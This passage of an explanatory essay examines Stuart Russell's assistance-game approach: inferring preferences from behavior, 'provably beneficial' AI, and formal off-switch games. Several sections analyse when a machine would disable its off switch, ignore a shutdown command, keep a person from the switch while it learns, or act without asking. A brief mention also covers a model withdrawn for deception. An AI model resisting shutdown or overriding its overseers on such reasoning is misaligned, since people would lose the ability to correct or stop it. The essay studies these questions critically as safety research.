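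The kitchen robot example shows why. The robot's best first move was to boil water, worth 0.7, rather than guess at a drink. Suppose it could also ask Nora what she wants first, losing 0.1 for disturbing her. A robot that has adopted the average as its fixed objective would still rate boiling water highest whatever she answered, so asking would only lower its score to 0.6. A robot that remains uncertain can ask and then brew the right drink, for 0.9. Russell expected the same reasoning to make machines ask permission and let people switch them off.

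### Why he did not settle for tools

Shah had suggested building many limited AI services instead of one machine with a grand objective. Russell discussed a similar proposal, "tool AI," on the podcast and gave two reasons why he thought it offered no safety.

One was that work on narrow tools produces general methods. Yann LeCun developed convolutional neural networks, now a foundation of modern deep learning, while building a system to read checks at AT&T. The other was that many useful tools have to be agents, meaning that they perceive their surroundings and choose actions. A Go program and a household robot that cleans and looks after the dog are both agents, though the robot acts in a much larger world than the Go board.

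The story about checks shows that narrow research won't stay narrow, but it doesn't show that a check reader is dangerous. These arguments also don't rule out a capable machine that does only narrow value learning. Russell's better argument against such a machine is the call from the hospital. Even a limited task can conflict with anything else the passenger cares about, so a machine that knows only the task will sometimes do it when it shouldn't. This doesn't show that the machine needs to know his entire preference structure, since it might be enough for it to recognize that something unusual has happened and ask.

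### Kasparov and the obvious move

The podcast's host, Lucas Perry, who had recently interviewed Armstrong, asked Russell about Armstrong's claim that nobody can infer preferences without assumptions about rationality. Russell agreed that people are far from perfectly rational, but denied that this makes it fundamentally impossible to learn about their preferences from their behavior.

Russell's example was Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. It is logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game but kept finding excellent moves because his decision-making was reversed. His displays of emotion would have to be reversed too, since he looked delighted when he won. This is the negated pair from Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, and Russell admitted that it fits everything an observer could see.

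He then asked what the word "preference" would mean if such explanations were acceptable. If a chess player keeps reaching positions where he can checkmate in one move, and resigns every time, Russell thought it made no sense to say that he wants to win. So part of what "preference" means is that people tend to act on their preferences when doing so is easy. Under this assumption, which he called *minimal rationality*, people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. For example, someone who keeps choosing a thousand dollars over a lump of coal prefers the money.

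An observer can use the easy cases to interpret the hard ones. Lee Sedol, a Go champion, made losing moves against the program AlphaGo in 2016. If an observer already knows from easier positions that he likes to win, the natural explanation is that he couldn't calculate the winning move. Assuming he was perfectly rational would instead imply that he wanted to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that any rule for turning reward functions into policies could count as a person's planner. Russell rejects this premise and admits only planners that get the easy choices right. In the earlier probability formula, this means setting $P(p)$ to zero, or close to it, for every planner that reliably gets them wrong. If the designers exclude the planner that usually picks the worse drink, the robot's confidence that Nora prefers coffee rises toward certainty instead of staying at 50 percent.

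This leaves the theorem intact, because minimal rationality is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann had said that a machine needs some such assumptions. When Perry pressed him, Russell said that he and Armstrong did not radically disagree and that their difference might be a matter of emphasis. The possibility of reversed explanations didn't worry him, because people infer one another's preferences reasonably well all the time.

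He named the reversed explanation "radical interpretation", borrowing the philosopher Donald Davidson's term for making sense of a stranger's words and acts from scratch. Davidson's solution was close to Russell's, since he thought an interpreter has to assume that the stranger is largely rational.

How much does minimal rationality settle? Nora's five explanations are a fair test. Treat her choice between coffee and tea as obvious when she is awake and has both in front of her:

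| Explanation of Nora's mornings | Does it survive minimal rationality? |
|---|---|
| Reasonable: she prefers coffee and slips when half asleep | Yes |
| Negated: she prefers tea and picks the worse drink when awake | No |
| Anti-greedy: everything she does is a mistake | No |
| Indifferent: she would act the same way whatever she wanted | No, if the rule covers what she would do with other preferences; otherwise yes, since no choice is wrong for someone who wants nothing |
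| Greedy: everything she does is exactly what she wants | Yes |

Assuming minimal rationality rules out the most alarming explanations, including the one that would lead a robot to serve the exact opposite of her values. But it cannot distinguish the reasonable explanation from the greedy one. To conclude that having tea while half asleep was a mistake, the robot needs a further assumption, such as that sleepiness doesn't change which drink she wants.

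The gap is wider when people make mistakes in easy choices. Nora's coffee at ten at night is as simple a choice as the coal and the money, and so is each cigarette for Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's essay. Read literally, minimal rationality implies that she values the late cup more than her sleep and that he values smoking. Russell wouldn't accept this, because he lists short-sightedness, weakness of will and loss of temper among the ways people depart from rationality. The word "generally" leaves room for such cases, but then someone has to decide which easy choices are exceptions.

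### Reading behavior in context

Minimal rationality was only a starting point. The ninth chapter of *Human Compatible* sets out a research program to go further, which Shah summarized as reverse-engineering human cognition using psychology, neuroscience, and AI. The aim is to model how preferences produce behavior, so that a machine can infer people's preferences from what they do.

Much of the difficulty comes from the way people plan. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that the real decision facing him was which commands to send to his 600 or so muscles from now until the heat death of the universe. Nobody can solve that problem, so people commit to plans, and then to smaller plans within them. Russell was answering Perry's questions because he had agreed to an interview, and he had agreed to the interview because he had written a book. He could have been trading stocks on his phone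 instead, or setting fire to the building for the insurance money, but he wasn't weighing those options.

The denominator of the noisy rationality formula sums over the actions a person could have taken. If the robot includes every physically possible action, it will treat the interview as evidence that Russell preferred talking to trading stocks at that moment, even though he never compared the two. To avoid this mistake, the robot first has to work out which plan he is carrying out and which options that plan leaves open.

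Requests need the same treatment. The philosopher Paul Grice studied how listeners work out what a speaker means from what she says, as when they understand "Can you pass the salt?" as a request for the salt. Russell's colleague Robert Wilensky built the Unix Consultant, a program that answered questions about managing computer files. If a user asks for more disk space, deleting every file would provide it, but the user presumably needs the other files for whatever she plans to do with the space. In another of Russell's examples, someone at a desert gas station 250 miles from the nearest town asks a robot for coffee, and the station has none. The request shows that she expected coffee to be available, but not that she would wait ten days for the robot to fetch some, so the robot should offer her tea.

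Even an engineer's choice of reward function is behavior. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that engineers choose a reward function because it works well in the environments where they test it. Suppose they train a robot to collect gold on a map of dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. The reward function gives lava no penalty, but any value for lava would have produced the same behavior in training, so the robot should conclude that it doesn't know whether lava is bad. The method doesn't specify how to act on that uncertainty, but with a cautious planner the robot goes around the lava. Shah admired the paper but pointed out that the same robot would also avoid pots of gold if it had never seen one in training.

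Russell also wanted machines to learn from the entire human record, including what people have written, filmed or broadcast. More data alone would not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but the record also contains many of people's opinions about mistakes. People regret losing their tempers, give each other advice about drinking, and write novels about bad marriages. A machine that relied on these opinions could learn a lot about which acts express values. How much it should rely on them is another normative assumption, though arguably one that is easier to write down than a list of human biases.

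The 2020 textbook describes the cognitive machinery between preferences and choices as "hard to invert" and adds that people may not have consistent preferences at all. Understanding the machinery would rule out many planners, but Armstrong's example of the button-pressing agent suggests that this might not be enough.

### What "provably beneficial" was meant to promise

Russell's stated aim was AI that is *provably beneficial* to people. This sounds like a guarantee that a machine will never do harm, but the book has something more specific in mind. A reader who commented on Shah's review quoted the kind of theorem Russell hoped for. Take a machine with specified components, connected to one another and to the world in a specified way, and with specified learning algorithms. Then, with very high probability, its behavior will be almost as good for people as the best that any machine with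 the same computing power and physical abilities could manage. In symbols,

$$\Pr\big[\,V \ge V^{*} - \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $V$ is the value of the machine's behavior to people, $V^{*}$ is the value of the best behavior possible for such a machine, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers. Russell compares the machine with others like it because finding the best behavior outright is almost certainly beyond any computer. The probability is there because a machine that learns can always be unlucky in its data. The theorem also has to hold however intelligent the components become.

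Nobody had such a theorem for a really intelligent machine, and Russell wrote that the field was a long way from one. He also warned that a proof applies to the real world only if its assumptions are true there. Engineers calculate the forces in a building as if steel beams were perfectly rigid. Real beams bend, but engineers can check that the forces would bend them only slightly, so the result carries over. In cryptography, attackers have broken systems that were proved secure by using routes the proofs had left out. Proofs about AI usually assume that the machine's program is separate from the world it acts on, which isn't true of a machine that can act on its own hardware.

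The assumption that matters most for the 2018 dispute links behavior to preferences. $V$ depends on what people really value, and the machine knows about that only through what they do, so any proof needs a premise about how people err. Russell's method is to replace unrealistic assumptions until the remaining ones are close enough to the truth, which requires some way to tell how close they are. The comparison with steel beams fails here because an engineer can measure how far a beam bends, but nobody can measure how far Nora's late coffee departs from her values without first deciding what those values are.

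The theorem would also cover only machines whose designers know how they work. The book says that if the task were to control a highly intelligent machine handed over as a black box, "we would be toast". Russell expected progress to come from conceptual breakthroughs, and in a 2021 lecture quoted in *Lessons from Stuart Russell*, a collection of his remarks, he doubted that deep learning would achieve what its enthusiasts expected. Shah had already objected that training alone might produce powerful systems. Such a system might then learn a different objective from the one its designers rewarded, and a theorem about the right objective would no longer apply. Shah's objection has held up better than Russell's forecast. The most capable systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, and nobody can determine their objectives by inspecting their parts.

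### Would markets reward it?

Russell's proposal required the whole field to change how it builds machines, and companies could have decided that the standard model was more profitable. By Shah's account, Russell is optimistic in the book because companies face enormous economic pressure to learn what people want, and the standard model is bad at learning this. Shah said he would pay a lot for an assistant that learned his preferences about meeting times and scheduled everything without asking.

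That is a good argument for narrow value learning. Scheduling an appointment was Christiano's own example of a narrow subgoal, and a company can sell an assistant that does this without any theory of what makes its users' lives go well. Russell's account of social media even counts against a broader reading, because in his view those companies damaged their users' preferences while making money by predicting clicks. The book also describes another way markets can fail to serve human welfare. A household robot that weighed everyone's interests equally might leave for Somalia, where people need its help more, so nobody would buy one. Customers will pay for a machine that learns their own preferences, or at least the preferences they notice it getting wrong.

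### Was this ambitious value learning?

*Human Compatible* appears to keep full preference inference as the goal. The objective is a person's overall preference structure, the evidence is everything people have ever done, and the research program is to invert human cognition, working backward from behavior to the preferences behind it. The 2018 essays had argued that these were inadequate.

But Russell also told the Future of Life Institute that he did not want machines whose values are identical to people's, and that putting the right objective into a machine was "just fundamentally impossible". One of his reasons was that people don't know their own preferences. He had never tried durian, which some people love and others find disgusting, so he didn't know whether he would like it, and a machine could not have found out by watching him, however long it watched. He expected that a machine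 would never learn everything about people's preferences, so it would have to act without knowing them all.

Shah made a similar distinction. In 2018 he remarked that researchers who make a machine uncertain about utility functions usually have a purpose other than ambitious value learning, and *Value Learning* places its essay on reward uncertainty in the part about narrow value learning. Russell's program is not ambitious value learning by the definition used in the 2018 dispute, which requires a utility function that is safe for a powerful machine to maximize, because it has the same objective but doesn't require the machine to finish learning it.

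It is harder to say whether this escapes the critics' argument. In his review, Shah called a complete model of how preferences relate to behavior "extremely hard to get completely right". He suggested that the model might not have to be completely right, because a machine that is uncertain about the reward will accept being shut down, and people could correct its mistakes as they appeared. It wasn't obvious to him that this would be enough. He thought the worst problems would arise if the machine's initial hypotheses left out the truth. Russell proposes in the book to prevent this by never giving any hypothesis zero probability.

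In the example of Nora's late coffee, an ambitious robot has to decide whether the cup is a mistake. Russell's robot can say that it isn't sure and ask whether she would like decaf. But if she says no, her answer is also behavior, and it comes from the same tired person with the same habits, so the robot still needs a view about when to believe her. Asking gives the robot time, and gives Nora a chance to say something different in the morning. That is plenty for a cup of coffee, but it is worth much less for a decision that she can't reverse or whose consequences she doesn't understand, and a machine far more capable than she is would face many of those.

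The two sides disagreed less about the theorem than about how good a model of human error has to be. The 2018 essays were about what it would take for a machine to be right about everything at once, while Russell assumed that a machine could be wrong about a lot as long as it accounted for that possibility.

### Russell's position in 2026

Russell still says much the same about the goal. In autumn 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's account of the interview, he said he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want. He also objected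 to treating alignment as something developers do once before leaving a machine to run by itself.

All of this is consistent with *Human Compatible*, since Russell had called identical values impossible in the month the book came out. He also still holds the third principle. In September 2026, he told The Existential Hope Podcast that whenever people make choices, they provide "evidence about what we want the future to be like" (*Lessons from Stuart Russell*).

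Russell's position on AI tools has shifted. In the same September interview, he said there was "a vision" in which people restrict AI to certain kinds of power tools and don't hand over the management of civilization. In 2019 he had rejected application-specific tools as a solution, arguing that building them wouldn't prevent general AI. The two positions are compatible, because the later one is about what people should choose to use. Still, people who restricted AI to power tools would have much less need for machines that understand anyone's complete preferences.

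The research has become more modest too. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, a field overview that lists Russell among those involved, describes the aim as making it easier for a model "to learn what humans want it to learn". The overview doesn't specify whether that means one task or everything a person values.

Russell also relies less on markets than the book did. In the October interview he wanted governments to require certification before a model goes on sale, as they do for passenger aircraft, and he preferred this to Anthropic's proposal to slow the pace of development. The month before, he had said that society should set a level of risk and require developers to show that a system meets it. A developer could pass such a test with a machine that has a poor model of people's preferences, as long as it can't do much damage.

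## Does uncertainty about preferences make a machine accept being switched off?

Russell could accept a machine that misunderstood Nora in places because he expected her to be able to stop it. But a machine may have reasons not to let her. A robot whose fixed goal is to fetch coffee does better by keeping people away from its off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot doesn't need to fear death to do this, as long as it can foresee that being switched off would stop it from completing its task.

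When Russell first raised such dangers with other AI researchers, the idea that people could just turn a system off kept coming up. Hadfield-Menell recalled on AXRP that this was one reason the Berkeley group wrote a paper about it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduced the problem to one decision and asked when a machine would leave it to a person.

### A single decision

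The robot is considering one action, which is worth $U$ to Nora. If she would be better off without it, $U$ is negative. The robot can act at once, bypassing her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can *defer*, which means telling her what it proposes and waiting while she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The model lets the robot choose whether Nora has a working switch because the researchers wanted to measure its incentive to get around her.

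The robot's payoff is whatever Nora gets, but it doesn't know $U$. Nora can't write down her utility function, but she can tell whether this particular action is good for her. If she is rational, she allows it when $U$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so deferring always yields the larger of $U$ and 0. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

because $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

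Russell illustrates this in *Human Compatible* with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. Sven Neth (2025) works through the numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Suppose the traveler is Nora, and the assistant assigns equal probability to every value of $U$ from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant defers, there is a 60 percent chance that Nora likes the hotel, which is then worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once, because her veto removes a 40 percent chance of a hotel worth −20 to her on average.

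The result holds even if the assistant is nearly sure that Nora will like the hotel. In Neth's second version, the possible values run from −10 to 90, so there is a 90 percent chance that she will. Booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5, so the assistant still defers, but the advantage has shrunk from 8 points to half a point. If interrupting Nora lowered the value to her by more than half a point, the assistant would book without asking.

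The robot defers because Nora's decision depends on $U$. If the switch worked at random and let the robot act half the time whatever the hotel was worth, waiting would be worth 5 in the first example, and the robot would do better to book. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues had tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept shutdown, and could at best make it indifferent. Their model included no person whose choice carried information about what the machine ought to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added such a person, which gave the machine a positive incentive to accept shutdown.

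Russell has presented the result in strong terms. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he listed as theorems that the robot has a positive incentive to let people switch it off and that it is "provably beneficial". He and Norvig state in their 2020 textbook that a machine has a positive incentive to allow shutdown if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. This is true of the robot in the game but not of machines in general, since designers could also reward a machine for shutting down, and an uncertain machine may not defer to someone it considers a poor judge.

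### When people press the wrong button

Suppose Nora decides wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), whatever the hotel is worth to her. When she decides correctly, deferring is worth 18 on average, as before. When she decides wrongly, she turns down the good hotels, for 0, and accepts the bad ones, for an average of 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Deferring is then worth

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 18 + \varepsilon \times (-8) = 18 - 26\,\varepsilon$$

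Booking at once is still worth 10, so the assistant defers only if $\varepsilon$ is below 4/13, or about 31 percent. That is a generous allowance for a decision about a hotel. But it shrinks quickly as the assistant becomes more confident:

| Possible values of the hotel | Book at once | Defer, if Nora is never wrong | Error rate at which the assistant stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31 percent |
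| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2 percent |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01 percent |

The limit depends on $G$, the expected gain from the good hotels, and $L$, the expected loss from the bad ones (18 and 8 in the first row). If the assistant is inclined to book, it defers only while $\varepsilon$ is below $L/(G+L)$. An assistant that sees almost no chance of harm expects little benefit from Nora's veto, so even a tiny doubt about her judgment is enough to stop it from deferring.

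The robot defers to Nora because it is uncertain about her preferences and also trusts her choices to follow them. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, observation alone can't justify that trust. If the robot thinks Nora is equally likely to be a good or a bad chooser, it learns nothing about the hotel from her answer. Deferring is then worth 5, so the robot books the hotel instead. Russell's assumption of minimal rationality restores deference by ruling out the bad chooser, but the designers have to supply that assumption.

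Hadfield-Menell accepts the point about observation. On AXRP, he imagined a pattern of firing neurons that reliably predicts what he will do next. The pattern might be anticipation of ice cream, which would represent a goal, or the trigger for a tic that he dislikes and can't stop. Without some normative assumption, he said, nobody could tell the two apart by observing him.

This is a problem for the assistance-game program. The 2018 critics wanted machines to have a good model of human mistakes, but the more mistakes a machine attributes to Nora, the more often it will have reason to overrule her. She would later be glad of this if the model were correct, but an incorrect model would make the machine overrule her when she wouldn't be glad of it, and she couldn't rely on her veto to fix the model.

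### Should a machine defer to a toddler?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had anticipated human error, and they didn't think a machine should always defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task, and the toddler couldn't recognize a fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

They modeled error as noisy rationality, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. In the formula given earlier, a high $\beta$ meant a careful chooser. Their paper uses the letter the other way round, so here $\tau$ (tau) stands for the amount of noise. The probability that Nora allows the action is

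$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-U/\tau)}$$

If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly Nora's willingness to allow the action rises as the action improves, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's gain from her decisions depending on how good the action is, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. If Nora were on average less likely to allow better actions, the first term would be negative and the robot would never defer.

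Nearly ten years later, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found exactly where the balance tips. The robot defers if and only if

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}$$

The robot stops asking Nora at a certain expected value. That threshold halves when the noise in her choices doubles, and quadruples when the spread of the robot's belief doubles.

How often Nora can err before the assistant stops deferring depends heavily on the kind of error she makes. With hotel values from −10 to 90, an error rate of 1.2 percent is enough to end deference if she is equally likely to err about every hotel. If her errors instead follow noisy rationality, most of them concern hotels she hardly cares about, and the assistant keeps deferring until her error rate reaches about 8 percent. This helps the defenders somewhat, but it assumes that people are more reliable when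 more is at stake, which isn't obviously true of smoking, or of any decision whose consequences people can't follow.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered whether designers could make a robot always defer by making it extremely uncertain. They simulated a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer and chooses how uncertain it is. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that made it more likely to defer but less useful, since a robot that has no idea what the customer wants doesn't know what to propose. The loss was larger for robots with more actions to choose from.

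### Is it enough to defer most of the time?

Neth, the source of the 1.2 percent figure, thinks the original result relies on implausibly strong assumptions. He says a machine might doubt what it hears because its microphone may be bad, or because Nora may be lying, perhaps for strategic reasons, or deceiving herself about what she likes. A machine built to ignore these possibilities would have a poor model of people. It would be very bad at the board game Diplomacy, in which players constantly mislead one another.

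He also distinguishes getting information from Nora from giving her a veto, which the original paper treated together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likened deference to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, but deference involves a veto as well as information. If the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 and Nora is wrong 2 percent of the time, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer while remaining free to ignore it is worth exactly 40, because the assistant will book the hotel regardless of what she says. The assistant can therefore be willing to listen to her without giving her a veto.

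Neth grants that the assistant *should* book in such a case if its prior is reasonable, since it is probably right about the hotel and Nora has probably misspoken. But the off switch was supposed to protect people from designers' mistakes, and he expects a correct prior over human preferences to be as hard to write down as a correct reward function. He borrows Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that people would approve, and slightly doubtful that it would understand their answer, it goes ahead without asking.

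Neth's other objection is that a machine may not value information. Good's theorem applies to an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes avoid free information because it might mislead them. So do some agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real machine will only approximate it, and an advanced one might know this. Neth has shown elsewhere that if an agent has any doubt that it will update exactly, it is rational for it to refuse free information in some situation.

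That second objection seems less worrying in practice. Designers can decline to build machines with unusual decision rules, as one of Neth's reviewers pointed out. Neth replied that many people are sensitive to risk and might want their machines to be too. "Some situation" could also be a very rare one. Misleading answers, by contrast, are common, and no choice of decision rule will get rid of them.

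The defenders' main reply is that nobody should want unconditional deference. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, said on the show that a machine that calculates whether to obey made him nervous. Hadfield-Menell answered by citing later work with Smitha Milli, in which a person repeatedly told a robot which of ten actions to take. They compared a robot that always obeyed with one that obeyed only when it expected this to be best. The second robot did better for the person, as it was bound to if its model was right. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't wait for instructions from a passenger who has just looked up from a book. Hadfield-Menell said that a strict off switch would be better in other situations, and that the choice depends on how well the designers have identified what matters to people.

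This is a sensible account of when to defer, but it gives up the guarantee, which is Neth's complaint. He does not object to the broad idea of teaching machines about preferences as they go along, and he allows that a machine might defer most of the time. But one refusal could be catastrophic if the machine is doing something irreversible, and "provably beneficial" implies more than deferring most of the time. He argues that strong assumptions give an impressive theorem about machines that may never exist, and that weakening them covers more machines but proves little.

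### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, Nora knows everything the robot knows. But a machine that reads faster than she does and has more sensors will often know things she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, studied this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). They kept the human perfectly rational, so none of the problems they found come from human mistakes of judgment.

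In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code, which is either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

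| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

The payoff is 0 if the code isn't run. Suppose the assistant always asks first. On version 1.0, the person faces an even chance of 3 or −5, so she says no. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or 5, so she says yes. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

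They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any question is about modern code, and says yes only on version 2.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other arrangement does as well. The assistant acts without asking her half the time, although they both want the same thing and she never makes an error.

The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. She could then approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can pass on everything it has seen, the other can make all the decisions. One side can also make all the decisions if it already knows everything relevant that the other knows.

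But partial remedies can make the assistant defer less. In a second version of the game there are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. If the person can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant's best policy is always to ask. If she sees the whole number, its best policy is to run one type of code without asking, and their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The extra digit lets her make a finer decision about the other type, but only if she can be sure that is the type the assistant is asking about. The assistant can also defer less when it knows less, or when it can send her slightly more information. In one family of games, a single additional message changes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking.

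In every one of these games, the assistant acts without asking the person because that gives her the highest payoff, and a defender could say that this is what assistance means. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in the model is whatever the players act to maximize, which may leave out part of what the person cares about. If so, an assistant that raises the payoff by not asking may take away her only chance to mention the rest. They also concede that they don't know how often such games arise outside their carefully built examples. The problem disappears in all of those examples if the machine can explain itself fully, but a person may not be able to take in a full explanation from a machine that has far more information than she does.

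### After the first decision

The Off-Switch Game ends as soon as the robot acts or someone switches it off. In his 2019 newsletter on *Human Compatible*, Shah pointed out that a real robot would carry on, and that this changes its incentives. Once it is off, it can't learn or be useful. It might therefore do better to disable the switch, take an action it is confident is harmless, such as doing nothing, and watch Nora until it understands why she wanted to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the same gap in their paper. The switch is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

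Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), give an example of this. (CIRL is the original name for the assistance game, and a *corrigible* machine is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.) The game lasts 100 rounds. In each round the robot can do $a$, which lowers the person's payoff by 1, or $b$, which raises it by 1, but the robot doesn't know which is which. It proposes $a$, and she tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would comply. With 99 rounds left, it ignores the instruction because it does better to sit out the rest of the round and then propose $b$, which could add as much as 99 to her payoff.

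Part of the problem is that the model gives the person only two answers. If she can also say "wait", meaning "don't do that, but stay on", she will use it whenever the robot might have another action worth proposing. The robot can then infer from an instruction to shut down that it has nothing useful to offer, so it has no reason to disobey. But this again requires her to be rational, and long plans are hard to judge. She could approve only small steps, one at a time, but then the robot would ask before picking up a mug and again before rinsing a plate. Her attention is valuable, so a robot that serves her preferences will sometimes act without asking.

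Shah thought his own scenario was "not obviously bad", since a robot that does nothing until it can be useful isn't catastrophic. He expected very bad outcomes only if the robot became confident in a wrong reward function. Freedman and Gleave reached a similar view. Their robots broke the strict rule, but typically paused or acted cautiously, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the person had just rejected. Gleave added that he would prefer an assistant that asked for his approval when it was unsure, rather than for every minor action, as long as its uncertainty was well calibrated.

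This reply overlooks one reason people switch machines off. In all of these models, switching the robot off means that its proposed action is worse than doing nothing. But people also switch a machine off because they no longer trust its judgment at all, including its judgment about what is harmless. A robot that disables the switch and waits is still relying on its own judgment that doing so is harmless.

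The original game also had only one robot. Agrawal and colleagues added a second and asked whether robots that each defer when alone would still defer together. They do if the value of their joint actions is the sum of the separate values, as with two unrelated errands. If the actions interact, as booking a flight and booking a hotel do, the robots may not defer together.

Some later researchers no longer rely on uncertainty about preferences to produce deference. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) have a machine choose at each step between acting and asking, while a human chooses whether to oversee it. The Off-Switch Game is a special case of their game, but their machine defers because it has learned from rewards to ask when the risk is high. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game and the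 uncertainty but adds a shutdown command, which the person sends together with her preferences about what the machine should do. It requires that preferences about shutdown not depend on preferences about those actions. In Russell's version they depend on each other, since the machine accepts the switch only because it expects Nora to use it well.

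## What happens when the machine's range of hypotheses leaves out the truth?

In the off-switch results, a machine defers only if it assigns some probability to its proposal being harmful. Designers decide which possibilities the machine considers, and they may leave out the true one. Suppose Nora's assistant judges hotels by price, comfort and distance, and all its hypotheses make one hotel worth between 5 and 15 to her. A night there would actually be worth −30 because her former husband runs the hotel, a reason the assistant has no way to represent.

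The assistant expects booking to be worth 10 on average. If it thinks Nora never makes mistakes, it is sure she will say yes, so asking is also worth 10 and it has no reason to prefer it. If it thinks she gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time, asking is worth only 9.9, so it books. If it asks anyway and she refuses, its beliefs don't change, because a refusal has the same 1 percent probability under every hypothesis it has. It treats her refusal as a mistake and still expects booking to be worth 10.

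Modeling her as noisily rational helps only a little. Refusals are then more likely for mediocre hotels than for good ones, and with moderate noise ($\tau = 5$) one refusal lowers the estimate from 10 to about 8.6. But the estimate can't fall below 5, however often she refuses. The assistant is still uncertain how good the hotel is, but booking is the right choice under every hypothesis it considers.

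### When there is nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a more general objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. He began with a case in which uncertainty seems to work. A machine considers three utility functions equally likely and starts acting on the first. When it sees its programmers heading for the off switch, it infers that the first function is wrong.

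Say a robot gardener thinks that Nora wants roses, vegetables or a lawn. It starts digging a rose bed, and she runs for the switch. That leaves vegetables and lawn at even odds. If the robot knew which she wanted, it could give her a garden worth 100. Half of each would be worth 50. Nora, working alone with a spade, would manage 60. Shutting down is therefore worth more than the robot's best compromise. In general, the robot prefers to shut down when

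$$\tfrac12 U_2(m) + \tfrac12 U_3(m) \;<\; \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3)$$

where $m$ is the best compromise, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ are what people would achieve by themselves if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were the true function. Nora can be a much worse gardener than the robot and still win this comparison, because she knows what she is aiming for.

Yudkowsky then added an option in which the robot keeps her away from the switch, watches her until it knows which garden she wants, and then plants it. If watching reduces the value by 5, this option is worth 95, well above 60. The robot therefore resists being switched off while it is still uncertain, because it foresees learning the answer later. This is the problem of *fully updated deference*, in which a machine stops deferring once it expects to learn nothing more about what people want, and may stop earlier if it foresees reaching that point.

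If Nora does want vegetables, she has an alarming afternoon but gets the garden she wanted. If she wants the garden left wild for the hedgehogs, which isn't among the robot's hypotheses, the robot will choose whichever of its three gardens best fits her behavior and plant it over her objections.

The robot may also still be uncertain when the evidence runs out. In that case it maximizes the average

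$$\bar U(x) = \sum_i P(i)\,U_i(x)$$

where $P(i)$ is the final probability of hypothesis $i$. Since these probabilities no longer change, $\bar U$ is a single fixed function, and the robot has the same reason to protect it as a coffee-fetching robot has to protect its errand. Shah made the same argument in a few sentences of *Future directions for ambitious value learning* in 2018.

Michael Cohen, in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, suggested that people who rely on a machine's uncertainty for safety should look at a different quantity:

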